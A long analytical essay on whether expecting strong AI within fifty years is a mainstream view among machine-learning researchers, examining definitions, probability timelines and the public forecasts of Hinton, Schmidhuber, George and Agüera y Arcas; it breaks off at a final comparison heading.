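# Is it a fringe or a mainstream view among machine-learning researchers that strong AI may arrive within fifty years?

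## What the claim says and what would make it mainstream

Strong AI means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work, including reasoning, planning, learning new skills and using language, about as well as people can. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive since the 1950s. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. His prediction was wrong, and for a long time afterwards few researchers would discuss strong AI except as a distant prospect.

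The subject came back in the mid-2010s. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, was advancing quickly, and several of its best-known researchers began to say publicly that human-level machines might be a few decades away. Others answered that hardly anyone in the field believed this. For example, an article in MIT Technology Review (2016) used a poll of eminent AI researchers to argue that the field did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future. But superintelligence means a machine far more capable than any human, which is harder to achieve than strong AI, so a reader could accept the whole article and still expect strong AI by 2065.

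People in this dispute often mean different things by the same claim. Whether "strong AI may arrive within fifty years" is a fringe or a mainstream opinion depends on what counts as strong AI, what probability "may" implies, when the fifty years begin, and what makes a view mainstream.

### Which machine

The term "strong AI" has an older meaning unrelated to dates. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. He argued against the strong view with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with rules, in English, for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he gives answers as good as a native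 speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position.

Whether or not Searle's argument works, it doesn't address what machines will be able to do. His story depends on the room performing perfectly, so someone who agrees with him entirely can also believe that machines will outperform people at every intellectual task by 2040.

The other meaning is about performance. In the Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes strong AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. Journalists still use the word "strong" this way. Fortune (2025) reported on company leaders who expect "strong" computer intelligence to overtake humans imminently, and on researchers who consider such talk marketing. The dispute about fifty years concerns only this meaning.

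Surveys usually use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because "human-level" is too vague. The milder of its two definitions, from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, is a machine that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. In a 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser showed how much this leaves open by offering a numerical version. His machine can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median worker in each, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Someone worried about jobs might prefer a threshold of 70% of occupations at human cost, while someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require the 90th-percentile worker's performance at any price. Each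 definition gives a different date, and Muehlhauser complained that forecasters rarely said which one they had in mind.

The stricter definition comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. In its first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) defined HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They wanted to capture what people mean by "human-level AI", and acknowledged that their definition was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, which should therefore produce earlier dates, other things being equal. In a later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether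 automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted.

The same surveys include a related question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers give very different dates for HLMI and FAOL, even though the two should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The newest AI Impacts survey, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), still includes both questions.

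HLMI in the strict sense requires more than strong AI does. A machine could match people at every intellectual task and still be unable to plumb a bathroom, or cost more than a plumber to do it. So a researcher who expects HLMI by a given date should also expect strong AI by then, but one who expects strong AI need not expect HLMI. A count of the researchers who expect HLMI within fifty years will, if anything, underestimate how many expect strong AI in that time.

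AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is now the everyday name for roughly the same thing as strong AI, and it is the least precise of these terms. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat it as a family of concepts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outdo humans at most economically valuable work. Other forecasters require a system that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, or one that matches a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. "Transformative AI", which some people forecast in place of AGI, is defined by its consequences, a change in society at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

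The looseness of the term "strong AI" matters more in 2026 than it did in 2015, because by a low enough standard the forecast has already come true. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that a survey of researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that some respondents think such a system exists today. Hardly anyone could claim that a machine already does every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

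Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it visibly affects society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The claim that strong AI may arrive within fifty years is about when the capability first exists, so a researcher who thinks firms will take decades to adopt the technology can still accept it.

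### A timeline is a curve

Almost all careful forecasters think about strong AI in terms of a timeline rather than the single date people usually ask for. A timeline is a set of probabilities that strong AI will have arrived by given years. Plotted by year, these probabilities form a curve that starts near zero and never falls.

Take an invented researcher, Mara, who in 2026 gives strong AI a 10% chance of having arrived by 2036, a 50% chance by 2056 and a 90% chance by 2096. Survey analysts typically work from just such a set of answers. As Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains, respondents to the AI Impacts surveys supply three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analyst fits a continuous curve to them. Grace and colleagues use a family of curves known as gamma distributions. One member of that family comes within a percentage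 point of all three of Mara's answers:

P(t) = 1 − (1 + t/17.9) × e^(−t/17.9)

Here t is the number of years after 2026. The formula also supplies the values in between.

| By the year | 2036 | 2046 | 2056 | 2076 | 2096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that strong AI has arrived | 11% | 31% | 50% | 77% | 90% |

Mara's median date is 2056, the year by which she gives strong AI a 50% chance of having arrived. She thinks arrival before 2056 is about as likely as arrival after it, and on this curve she gives the year 2056 itself less than a 2% chance. Newspapers therefore get it wrong when they report a median date as "researcher predicts human-level AI in 2056", as they tend to do. Readers also can't tell from the median date how sure she is, since a colleague with the same median might put his 10% point at 2028 and his 90% point at 2300.

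Some people publish forecasts that give probabilities for several dates. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This is about as clear as such forecasts get, because it specifies both what is being predicted and how likely it is by each date.

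### How much chance "may" stands for

On Mara's curve, the chance of strong AI by 2076 is 77%, so in one sense she obviously believes that it may arrive within fifty years. But people use the sentence "strong AI may arrive within fifty years" to make at least three different claims.

On the weakest reading, the chance that strong AI will arrive within fifty years is too large to ignore. Any cut-off is a convention, but 10% is reasonable, since most people would take a 10% chance of something so consequential seriously. On a stronger reading, arrival is more likely than not, which means the median date falls within the fifty years. On the strongest, arrival is nearly certain, at 90% or more. Mara accepts the first two readings and rejects the third.

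Public statements often make only the weakest form of the claim. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, Bostrom calls human-level AI within a small number of decades "credible" and adds that the uncertainty is great in both directions. This commits him only to the view that it is a real possibility. A colleague who doubted it and put the chance at 30% would not be contradicting him, though a reporter could easily present the two as opponents.

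In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*, a reference page that collects such forecasts. A straight line between his last two points gives roughly 55% by 2071, fifty years after the forecast. He therefore accepts "live possibility" and, by a small margin, "more likely than not", but is far from "nearly certain". Muehlhauser's 2016 forecast was vaguer, a 70% interval of something like 10 to 120 years. If he meant to leave equal chances at both ends, he put about 15% on the first ten years, which makes arrival within fifty years a live possibility, and only about 85% on the first 120, which excludes near-certainty. His median date could fall on either side of the fifty-year mark.

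Some researchers decline to give any numbers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, told an interviewer that he did not find it plausible that anyone could know how many years or decades human-level AI will take (The Next Web, 2023). That doesn't imply he thinks it is far off. Someone who cannot say whether strong AI is ten or two hundred years away spreads their probability over a wide range of dates, which usually puts well over 10% on the next fifty years. To reject even the weakest reading of the claim, a researcher needs a positive reason to think that strong AI is remote or impossible.

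### Fifty years from when

A fifty-year window starting in 2015 ends in 2065, while one starting in 2026 ends in 2076. A researcher whose median date for strong AI has stayed at 2070 would therefore have put the chance of its arriving within fifty years below half in 2015, but would put it above half in 2026.

The passing of time also changes the curve itself. Suppose Mara had given her three answers in 2015, with every date eleven years earlier. She would then have put 77% on strong AI (as she defines it) arriving by 2065, including about 13% on its arriving by 2026. If 2026 comes without it and she has learned nothing else, she should spread that 13% over the years that remain. Her chance for 2065 then drops from 77% to 73%, and her chance for 2076 drops from 85% to 83%. She is slightly more doubtful about every calendar date, but more confident that strong AI will come "within fifty years",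 because that deadline has moved from 2065 to 2076.

Muehlhauser suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will come may put it 10 to 50 years away by default, because a sooner date seems to need a visible path and a later one feels overconfident. He judged from a chart of past forecasts that the median had slipped by about one year per calendar year, but he was reading the chart by eye, so the slope deserves little weight. Still, if the habit is common, a field could agree in every decade that strong AI is due within fifty years, and the agreement would be very weak evidence that it is. Recording the predicted calendar date alongside the number of years would make such slippage visible.

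### What counts as mainstream

The simplest test is what share of researchers hold the view, though there is no agreed threshold. A view held by half of a field is mainstream by any standard, and one held by 2% is fringe. A view held by a third is a minority view, but hardly a fringe one.

Another test is how many researchers consider the view reasonable, meaning that a competent colleague could hold it, whether or not they hold it themselves. Scientists often regard rival hypotheses as reasonable even when they think them unlikely. Surveys seldom measure whether researchers consider a view reasonable. The 2023 AI Impacts survey came fairly close when Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, but a person can disagree strongly with a colleague and still respect the colleague's opinion.

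Another sign that the view is mainstream would be that researchers can state it in a talk, a grant application or a job interview without hurting their careers. Researchers can suffer professionally for expecting strong AI soon or, in a company built on that expectation, for not expecting it.

A view can pass one of these tests and fail another. Many researchers might privately hold an opinion that each expects the others to laugh at. Such an opinion would find support in an anonymous survey but could hurt a job candidate, and the field's public statements would understate how many people hold it. An idea that few people hold can also be acceptable to the rest of the field when a handful of respected people defend it. *Thoughts on short timelines*, an undated blog post, describes something like the first case for a much shorter window. It notes that in some surveys machine-learning researchers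 give human-level intelligence within ten years a chance too large to neglect, yet the author's impression from talking to the community is that most people confidently dismiss the idea and do not engage with it. This is one person's impression, and the conflict may be smaller than it seems, since someone who gives an event a 10% chance can sincerely say in conversation that it won't happen.

A view is the consensus only if nearly everyone holds it, but it can be mainstream with much less agreement. If 60% of researchers thought strong AI more likely than not within fifty years and 40% thought it less likely than not, both opinions would be mainstream and neither would be the consensus. A few eminent dissenters are enough to undermine a claim of consensus, but their dissent doesn't show that the view they oppose is fringe. Whether there is a consensus can also depend on what "may" means.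 Nearly everyone might agree that strong AI within fifty years is a real possibility, while the field is evenly divided on whether it is likely.

The mid-2010s charge that hardly anyone in the field believed it is about numbers, and two counts answer most of it. Each researcher's probability curve for HLMI, read at the fifty-year mark, shows whether that researcher gives it at least a 10% chance and whether they give it more than 50%. If few researchers reach even 10%, the view is fringe. If many pass 50%, it is mainstream in a sense that no sceptic could fairly dispute. If most reach 10% but few pass 50%, "it may happen" is mainstream and "it will probably happen" is a minority opinion. The 90% mark matters only for testing the claim that arrival is almost certain. Judging whether the view is considered reasonable, and whether expressing it harms careers, requires evidence about how researchers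 treat colleagues who hold it and what happens to those who say so openly.

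## What Hinton, Schmidhuber, George and Agüera y Arcas said

Most of what researchers have said in public about strong AI comes from interviews, talks and overheard conversations. Hardly anyone gives a journalist a full curve like Mara's, so readers have to work out from a sentence or two what the speaker was forecasting and how confidently. People who argue that the field takes strong AI within fifty years seriously sometimes cite Geoffrey Hinton, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Dileep George and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, all well-known researchers. Four people can't represent a field of many thousands, but their views are worth getting right because people often quote them loosely.

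### Recording a statement

Anyone using a statement as evidence should record the speaker's exact words, the date, the event they were talking about, the probability they stated or implied, any condition they attached, and the job they held at the time. The exact words matter because paraphrasing easily turns "may" into "will", the date because a forecast of "in thirty years" counts from it, and the job because an employer can influence what a person says in public.

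The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, reports that the Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton gave AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10% chance of never arriving. These figures show that he considered strong AI within fifty years a real possibility, but they don't quite show that he thought it more likely than not, because he left 65% for all the years after 2030 and didn't say how much of that fell before 2065. The record also lacks his exact words and his definition of AI.

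If a speaker gave no probability, the record should leave that entry blank. It can still list the probabilities that the speaker's words would allow, which is often enough to decide between the three readings of "may".

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton spent his career on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. When the journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in 1983, most AI researchers were trying to make machines reason by manipulating symbols, and Wright (2026) recalls describing Hinton's approach as outside the mainstream. It became mainstream after 2012, when two of Hinton's students won a major image-recognition contest using deep learning, which means neural networks with many layers.

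Hinton's best-known early forecast dates from 2015, when he was working for Google and gave the keynote at a Royal Society conference. Afterwards, a reporter for The New Yorker heard him tell Bostrom, in a crowd of researchers, that he didn't expect AI for decades. "No sooner than 2070," he said, and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless."

In the second remark, Hinton was pessimistic about the consequences of such a machine, not about whether it could ever be built. Earlier that day, Bostrom had complained about a camp of people who think it is hopeless to try to control AI. When Bostrom asked Hinton what he meant, Hinton answered that political systems would use AI to terrorise people.

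Taken literally, Hinton's first remark, made in 2015, gave strong AI no chance of arriving within fifty years, or by 2065, and anyone who cited him that year as a believer misrepresented his view. But few people word probabilities carefully while chatting after a conference. He probably meant that it would take half a century or more, and he might well have admitted some chance of an earlier date if pressed. He also didn't define "A.I.", although in a conversation with Bostrom he can hardly have meant anything less than a human-level machine.

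A much better record exists for 2018, when the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI and let each of them revise the edited transcript. In Hinton's chapter of *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Ford proposed defining AGI as an AI that can reason in a general way, like a human. Hinton accepted the definition but doubted the usual picture of how AGI would arrive. He expected neural networks to become much better than people at some tasks while staying much worse at others, with reasoning among the last to be solved. He also expected advanced intelligence to come from communities of systems that pool what they learn, and he didn't think anyone would build a single all-purpose machine like the android in Star Trek. He said only that general reasoning was "not going to happen for quite a long time".

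Ford then asked him about a more definite event, a machine passing a two-hour Turing test, in which it has to hold a wide-ranging conversation as well as a person could. Hinton saw a "reasonable amount of probability" that this would happen in 10 to 100 years, and a very small probability that it would happen before the end of the next decade. He also saw a big probability that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus, would wipe out humanity within the hundred years.

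His range runs from 2028 to 2118, and fifty years from the interview is 2068. If he spread his probability evenly over those ninety years, 44% of it would fall by 2068. The chance of the machine arriving by then would be at least 10% if he gave the whole range at least 23%, and "a reasonable amount" surely means more than that. But even if he had been certain that the machine would arrive within the range, an even spread would give only a 44% chance by 2068. The chance could exceed 50% only if he favoured the early decades, and nothing he told Ford suggests that he did. The interview therefore supports only the kind of claim that, in 2018, he thought a machine that could pass the two-hour test within fifty years was a real possibility. Strong AI would presumably be less likely by that date, since it requires more than good conversation.

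Ford also asked everyone for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Hinton's answer would have given his median date, but only Kurzweil (2029) and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2200) answered on the record.

Headlines from Hinton's years at Google are less useful. VentureBeat reported in a headline that he and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, consider AGI nowhere close to being a reality. The two men's views differed, although readers could easily conclude otherwise from the headline. When Ford pointed out that Hassabis believed he could build the sort of system Hinton doubted, Hinton replied that they simply had different predictions about the future. "Nowhere close" could also describe a forecast of either fifteen or ninety years. The headline of the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, according to which AI will "eventually"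 surpass the human brain, gives no date.

In 2020 Hinton made a claim that sounds far bolder. He told MIT Technology Review that he believed deep learning would be enough to replicate all of human intelligence, but thought it would need "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". Slashdot's *Deep Learning is Going To Be Able To Do Everything* reproduces part of his answer. His example was the transformer, a network design from 2017 that represents the meanings of words very well and that almost all the best language systems had since adopted.

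This is a conditional forecast about method, with no date. To get a date from it, a reader needs to know how many breakthroughs are missing and how often they come. A commenter on *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a set of email answers from about 2011, tried this calculation. He guessed that human-level AI needed three to seven more advances on the scale of information theory and that one arrives about every 25 years, which gave him a median date of 2150. Another commenter objected that the number of people working on hard technical problems keeps growing, so advances should come faster. If one came every five years, three to seven would take 15 to 35 years. Hinton's sentence is compatible with both answers, so it supports none of the three readings by itself.

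#### The change of mind

In 2023 Hinton left Google and publicly revised his forecast. He said he had previously thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, and now thought it was 5 to 20 years away. Counted from 2023, the old range is 2053 to 2073 and the new one is 2028 to 2043. His account of his old view fits the earlier record fairly well, since the 2070 date he named at the Royal Society falls within that older range.

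Anyone who expects a machine smarter than people by 2043 should also expect strong AI by then. Hinton's new range lies well inside fifty years, so his later position clearly counts as "more likely than not", even allowing for a good deal of hedging. It is harder to tell whether he thought strong AI nearly certain, because he never said how much of his probability the range was meant to hold. If it was meant to hold 80%, with the rest split equally between earlier and later dates, he put 90% on arrival by 2043.

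Hinton was less definite in an interview with Lazarus for The Spectator. Lazarus calls AGI the next landmark and describes it as AI at least as competent as a human thinker. Hinton said AI was already comparable to people in intelligence, although "not as good", and that it would get smarter than us not in a hundred years or in fifty, but in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". He introduced this forecast as something "many people think". He plainly agrees with them, but that phrase and the two uses of "maybe" make the forecast more tentative.

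Hinton gave several reasons for the revision, the first being how much an artificial network can learn with few connections. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton put the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion, which is 100 to 200 times fewer. Yet he reckoned that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He suggested that the artificial network might have a "much better learning algorithm" than the brain. This was a large change for Hinton, who had spent decades treating the brain as the example to learn from.

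The second is about speed of learning. Researchers had long criticized neural networks for needing vastly more data and energy than a person to learn something new. Hinton argued that this was no longer true of systems like GPT-4.

He also thought that machines can draw on more experience than people can. MIT Sloan reports his comparison with a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and would notice trends that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss. He had made part of this argument to Ford in 2018, when he said that people can't hand over their knowledge directly, because one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's differently wired brain. They have to teach by example, which is slow. Identical copies of a program can pass whatever one copy learns straight to the others.

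The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023) links Hinton's growing worry to the time he spent with ChatGPT.

These reasons support the claim that digital networks could overtake brains better than they support any particular number of years. A sceptic can also reply to the comparison of connections that GPT-4 learned from far more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so it is good at packing a lot of material into few connections, while a child is good at learning from very little. The sceptic can add that nobody has shown which of these abilities matters more for intelligence. Knowing many facts also isn't the same as reasoning well, and Hinton had expected reasoning to come late. But his argument does remove one ground for his earlier caution. If artificial networks already learn better than brains in some respects, engineers don't have to wait for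 neuroscientists to discover how the brain learns.

Some of Hinton's later remarks mention time without forecasting when strong AI will arrive. The title of his interview in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes his phrase "It's Far Too Late", which refers to stopping AI. In January 2024 he told a class at the University of Chicago that he had timed his life perfectly and would "die before the end". He was 76, so the joke hardly narrows the date. The New Yorker (2024) described him as apparently certain that things would go wrong soon, but "soon" is the reporter's word. When he spoke of "maybe a year" in September 2026, he meant the time people have left to act.

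*Timelines to AGI*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, lists his forecast as 2028 to 2053 and notes that he first thought it would take until at least 2070. The page doesn't date either statement or say what event he meant. Five to twenty years from 2023 would end in 2043, not 2053, so the page's range either comes from another remark or is a mistake, and a reader can't tell which.

### Jürgen Schmidhuber

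Schmidhuber has talked about human-level machines far more often than Hinton, but has almost never given probabilities for them. He has long been scientific director of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, and has been president of the company NNAISENSE since 2014. His group developed long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that can retain information over long sequences, which made it useful for speech recognition and translation.

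Schmidhuber comes nearest to stating a probability in the email exchange *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. The interviewer asked how likely it was that an AI at or somewhat below human level would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days. Schmidhuber answered "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own group's work seemed to be almost there. He cited his Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will be useful.

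The question, however, was about what would happen once such an AI existed, so he may not have been saying anything about when it would arrive. The phrase "for the next few decades" suggests that he was including the arrival of the first human-level machine, in which case he considered strong AI within a few decades very likely. This second interpretation is more natural, but it rests on one short reply.

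#### From crows to people

In *Jürgen Schmidhuber Explains the Big Expectations of Artificial Intelligence* (33rd Square, January 2016), Schmidhuber thought it would take only "a couple of years" to build an AI on the level of a little monkey or a crow, which can use tools. After that, he said, "the step to human-level AI may not be that huge".

He gave a date only for AI at the level of crows and monkeys, though people have taken this as a forecast of human-level AI within a few years. He didn't say how long the second step, to human-level AI, would take, only that it "may not be that huge". Someone certain of crow-level AI by 2018 could still have no idea whether human-level AI would follow in ten years or two hundred.

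Others disagree widely about how long that step will take. When IEEE Spectrum asked ten people in 2017 when computers would be as capable as the brain, Brooks changed the question to cover both intelligence and consciousness. He estimated 50 to 100 years for a machine that matches a dog, and well over 100, maybe many hundreds, for one that matches a person. The New Yorker describes a scenario of Bostrom's in which researchers labour for decades to get from a mouse to a chimpanzee and then to a dim human, only to find the remaining step to a genius trivial. Schmidhuber thinks the hard part is mostly over once a machine matches a monkey, while on Brooks's view at least half of the wait may still lie ahead.

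It is also unclear what would count as reaching a crow's level. Schmidhuber mentioned tool use "and all kinds of things" but proposed no test, so nobody can say exactly when the forecast came true or failed. In April 2017 he thought AI had not reached that level yet, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*.

#### Computing power

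Schmidhuber began his reply to the question in IEEE Spectrum with "Soon", and the rest of his answer was about hardware. He said computing has become roughly ten times cheaper every five years since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer in 1941. He predicted that cheap devices would before long have the raw computing power of a human brain, and a few decades later that of all human brains together.

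The trend makes his dates easy to reconstruct. If computing must become R times cheaper before some goal is affordable, the wait is

years = 5 × log₁₀(R)

In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, Schmidhuber said that a person's cortex has 100,000 times more connections than one of the artificial networks of the day. He expected computing to become 100,000 times cheaper in 25 years, and gave 2041 as the year when a network with as many connections as a cortex would cost the same as one of those networks. Scientific American's *Falling Walls* contains the same calculation, starting from networks with about a billion connections.

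Schmidhuber had given an earlier date in March 2015, when he answered questions from the public on Reddit. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* includes his reply to a question about where machine learning would be in 5, 10 and 20 years. He skipped the ten-year question as very difficult. For 2035, he expected computers to be more than 10,000 times faster at the same price if Moore's law held, which would put something like the power of a human brain in a small portable device. A factor of 10,000 takes 20 years on his trend, so the gap between 2035 and 2041 comes mostly from using a different factor and doesn't mean he had become more cautious.

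Even if matching the brain took a thousand times more computing than he assumed, the date would move by only 15 years, from 2041 to 2056. Over fifty years, the same trend would make computing ten billion times cheaper. Anyone who accepts the price trend and thinks it will continue should therefore expect brain-scale hardware well within fifty years.

But a computer with as many connections as a cortex can't necessarily do what a cortex does. Bostrom made this point in his answer to IEEE Spectrum. He thought hardware would roughly match the brain before too long, but that progress in algorithms was harder to predict. Schmidhuber was more optimistic about algorithms. He told BCG that he had believed since the 1970s or 1980s that intelligence is simple, and that its essence would fit in something like ten lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. He also thought researchers were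 "rather close to the final solution", and that faster hardware would bring many superhuman results even without new algorithms.

Together, the two beliefs seem to lead naturally to the conclusion that human-level AI will arrive by about 2040. Schmidhuber didn't draw that conclusion in the BCG interview, and he ended his Reddit answer about 2035 by saying that he had "no idea what is going to happen". Hinton's view in 2020 that quite a few conceptual breakthroughs were still to come shows how contestable the second belief is.

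The headline of Science in Poland's *Scientist* reports Schmidhuber as saying that we are only a few decades away from AI with the capabilities of the human brain, but it omits his condition. In the text, he says that computers will reach those capabilities in the coming decades if their speed keeps growing at the current rate.

#### His clearest forecasts

Two statements from 2016 are more directly about the arrival of strong AI. In October he told Computer Vision News (2016) that "in not so many decades" machines may for the first time be better general problem solvers than humans. Such machines would be strong AI by any reasonable definition, and "not so many decades" must mean fewer than five. Because he said "may", the statement supports only the view that strong AI within fifty years is a live possibility.

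Schmidhuber made a firmer prediction at the WIRED2016 conference. According to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he told the audience that in 2050 there "will be trillions of self-replicating robot factories on the asteroid belt". It is hard to see how that could happen unless machines had matched human engineers well before 2050. If he meant this as a forecast, he thought strong AI before 2050 more likely than not, and probably much more likely. But he may have been less careful in entertaining a conference audience than he would have been in answering a survey, and the year before he had told Reddit that his imagination was biased and limited. It seems fair to credit him with the second reading of "may", though with less confidence than in Hinton's case.

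Markoff (2016), in *When A.I. Matures, It May Call Jürgen Schmidhuber 'Dad'*, reported that some of Schmidhuber's peers rolled their eyes at his grand vision that self-aware or "conscious machines" are just around the corner. A researcher could find that vision absurd for Searle's reasons, or because "just around the corner" is too soon, and still expect machines to match human performance by 2065.

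### Dileep George

George seems never to have publicly given a date or a probability for strong AI. He has worked towards it for two decades. In 2005 he and Jeff Hawkins co-founded Numenta, a company that builds on theories of the brain. He left to co-found the AI company Vicarious in 2010, moved to DeepMind when it acquired Vicarious in 2022, and later joined the Astera Institute.

George's time at Vicarious shows that he thought strong AI worth attempting, but we can't infer from it the date by which he thought strong AI would more likely than not arrive. Someone who starts a company to build general intelligence presumably thinks he has some chance of seeing it work. However, people also work on problems that they expect their students' students to solve, and an entrepreneur with a 5% chance of an enormous success may be making a sensible bet.

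Dileep George's statements at DeepMind are about what kind of machine strong AI will be and how people should treat it. Faggella titled his interview with George for the podcast The Trajectory "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor". That advice only makes sense if strong AI is possible, and it would be odd to give it if strong AI were centuries away, but George didn't say when he expects it. He also suggested that if AI develops gradually, people will notice problems as they arise and adapt to them. This is a view about the pace of change once it begins, and it is as consistent with a start in 2030 as with one in 2070.

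George doubts that large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, will lead to powerful general AI. He has compared them to airships, which were for a time bigger and more successful than the Wright brothers' aeroplanes. He and a few others are working on the equivalent of the aeroplane, which he expects to come from understanding how the human cortex learns. In his view, this approach performs far worse than language models now but will eventually surpass them.

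Progress in language models has persuaded many people to expect strong AI sooner, but it gives George much less reason to do so because he is waiting for a different discovery. He could expect that discovery in five years or in fifty. Schmidhuber said on Reddit in 2015 that he saw no evidence that Hawkins's system could contribute to more powerful AI. The four men would have disagreed about how to reach strong AI even if they had all named the same decade.

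George treats strong AI as possible, but he has so far published no number that could be used to test any of the three readings. A survey analyst would therefore have no answer to record for him.

### Blaise Agüera y Arcas

Like George, Google vice-president Agüera y Arcas hasn't published a date for the arrival of strong AI, but in his case it's because he thinks general intelligence is already here.

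He didn't always think so. In 2015 his team at Google was working on next-word prediction for phone keyboards. In a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he said that he absolutely did not expect this work to produce general intelligence, and that he knew nobody who claimed it would. He believed that some arrangement of artificial neural networks could probably do what brains do, which was why he had been excited to join Google. Networks were beginning to recognise images well, but writing a poem, or a program from a plain-language description, still seemed "leaps and bounds away". He expected some special ingredient to be necessary, and he thinks nearly everyone else did too.

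This is a recollection from eleven years later, and people tend to remember their old opinions as neater than they were. But it counts against his later view, which makes it more credible. In 2015 he thought strong AI was possible in principle but saw no route to it from his own work, which implies no particular timeline.

He changed his mind in 2021, after staying up late talking to LaMDA, a language model that Google had built. He says it was really dumb by later standards, but it could write a short working function that was not in its training data, analyse a short poem, and explain why a joke was funny. It could also use a new term that he had made up and defined. He concluded that reaching what he would call general intelligence would take more scale and some tweaking, but no great qualitative jump.

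In 2023 Agüera y Arcas argued with Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, that artificial general intelligence already exists. He defended the idea at greater length in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), where he treats intelligence as prediction, whatever the predictor is made of. On this account, a bacterium that models its surroundings well enough to survive has some intelligence, and so does a language model, which learns by predicting what comes next in a sequence. He holds that brains do fundamentally the same thing. In the interview he said he was extremely confused by people who deny that the models have general intelligence, since they are better than he is at many things.

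He doesn't claim that the models can do everything people can. He calls them "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others. They still lack a proper long-term memory. A top model's context window, the text it can take in at once, can hold about as much as *The Lord of the Rings*. But the model forgets nothing within that text and keeps poor track of changes, so its answers get worse in a long exchange when the user changes direction. A few years ago some people hoped that a large enough window would serve as long-term memory, and he thinks it is now clear that it won't. His book lists memory among the remaining gaps, which he thinks can probably be fixed.

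Hinton made almost the same observation in 2018, when he predicted that networks would far surpass people at some things while lagging at others, and concluded that general reasoning was a long way off. Agüera y Arcas sees the same unevenness and concludes that general intelligence has arrived. Much of their disagreement comes from where they set the threshold. For Agüera y Arcas, a machine has general intelligence if it can do a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, while strong AI also has to match people across the whole range. Someone could accept every factual claim in the interview and still not expect strong AI until 2090, because they think long-term memory will prove very hard.

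For the same reason, nobody should count him as having forecast strong AI within fifty years. Under his definition, strong AI already exists, so the claim is true on all three readings of "may". Under the stricter definition, he has said only that the remaining gaps look fixable, without saying when. The most natural guess is that he considers strong AI within fifty years a live possibility.

Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that his view, that current models *already* have general intelligence, was not the majority view in 2021 and still isn't. In his experience, ordinary people are happy to call AI intelligent, while specialists have qualms. His remark doesn't show that belief in strong AI is unusual among researchers, because a colleague who thinks current models lack general intelligence may still expect strong AI in ten years.

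### The four side by side

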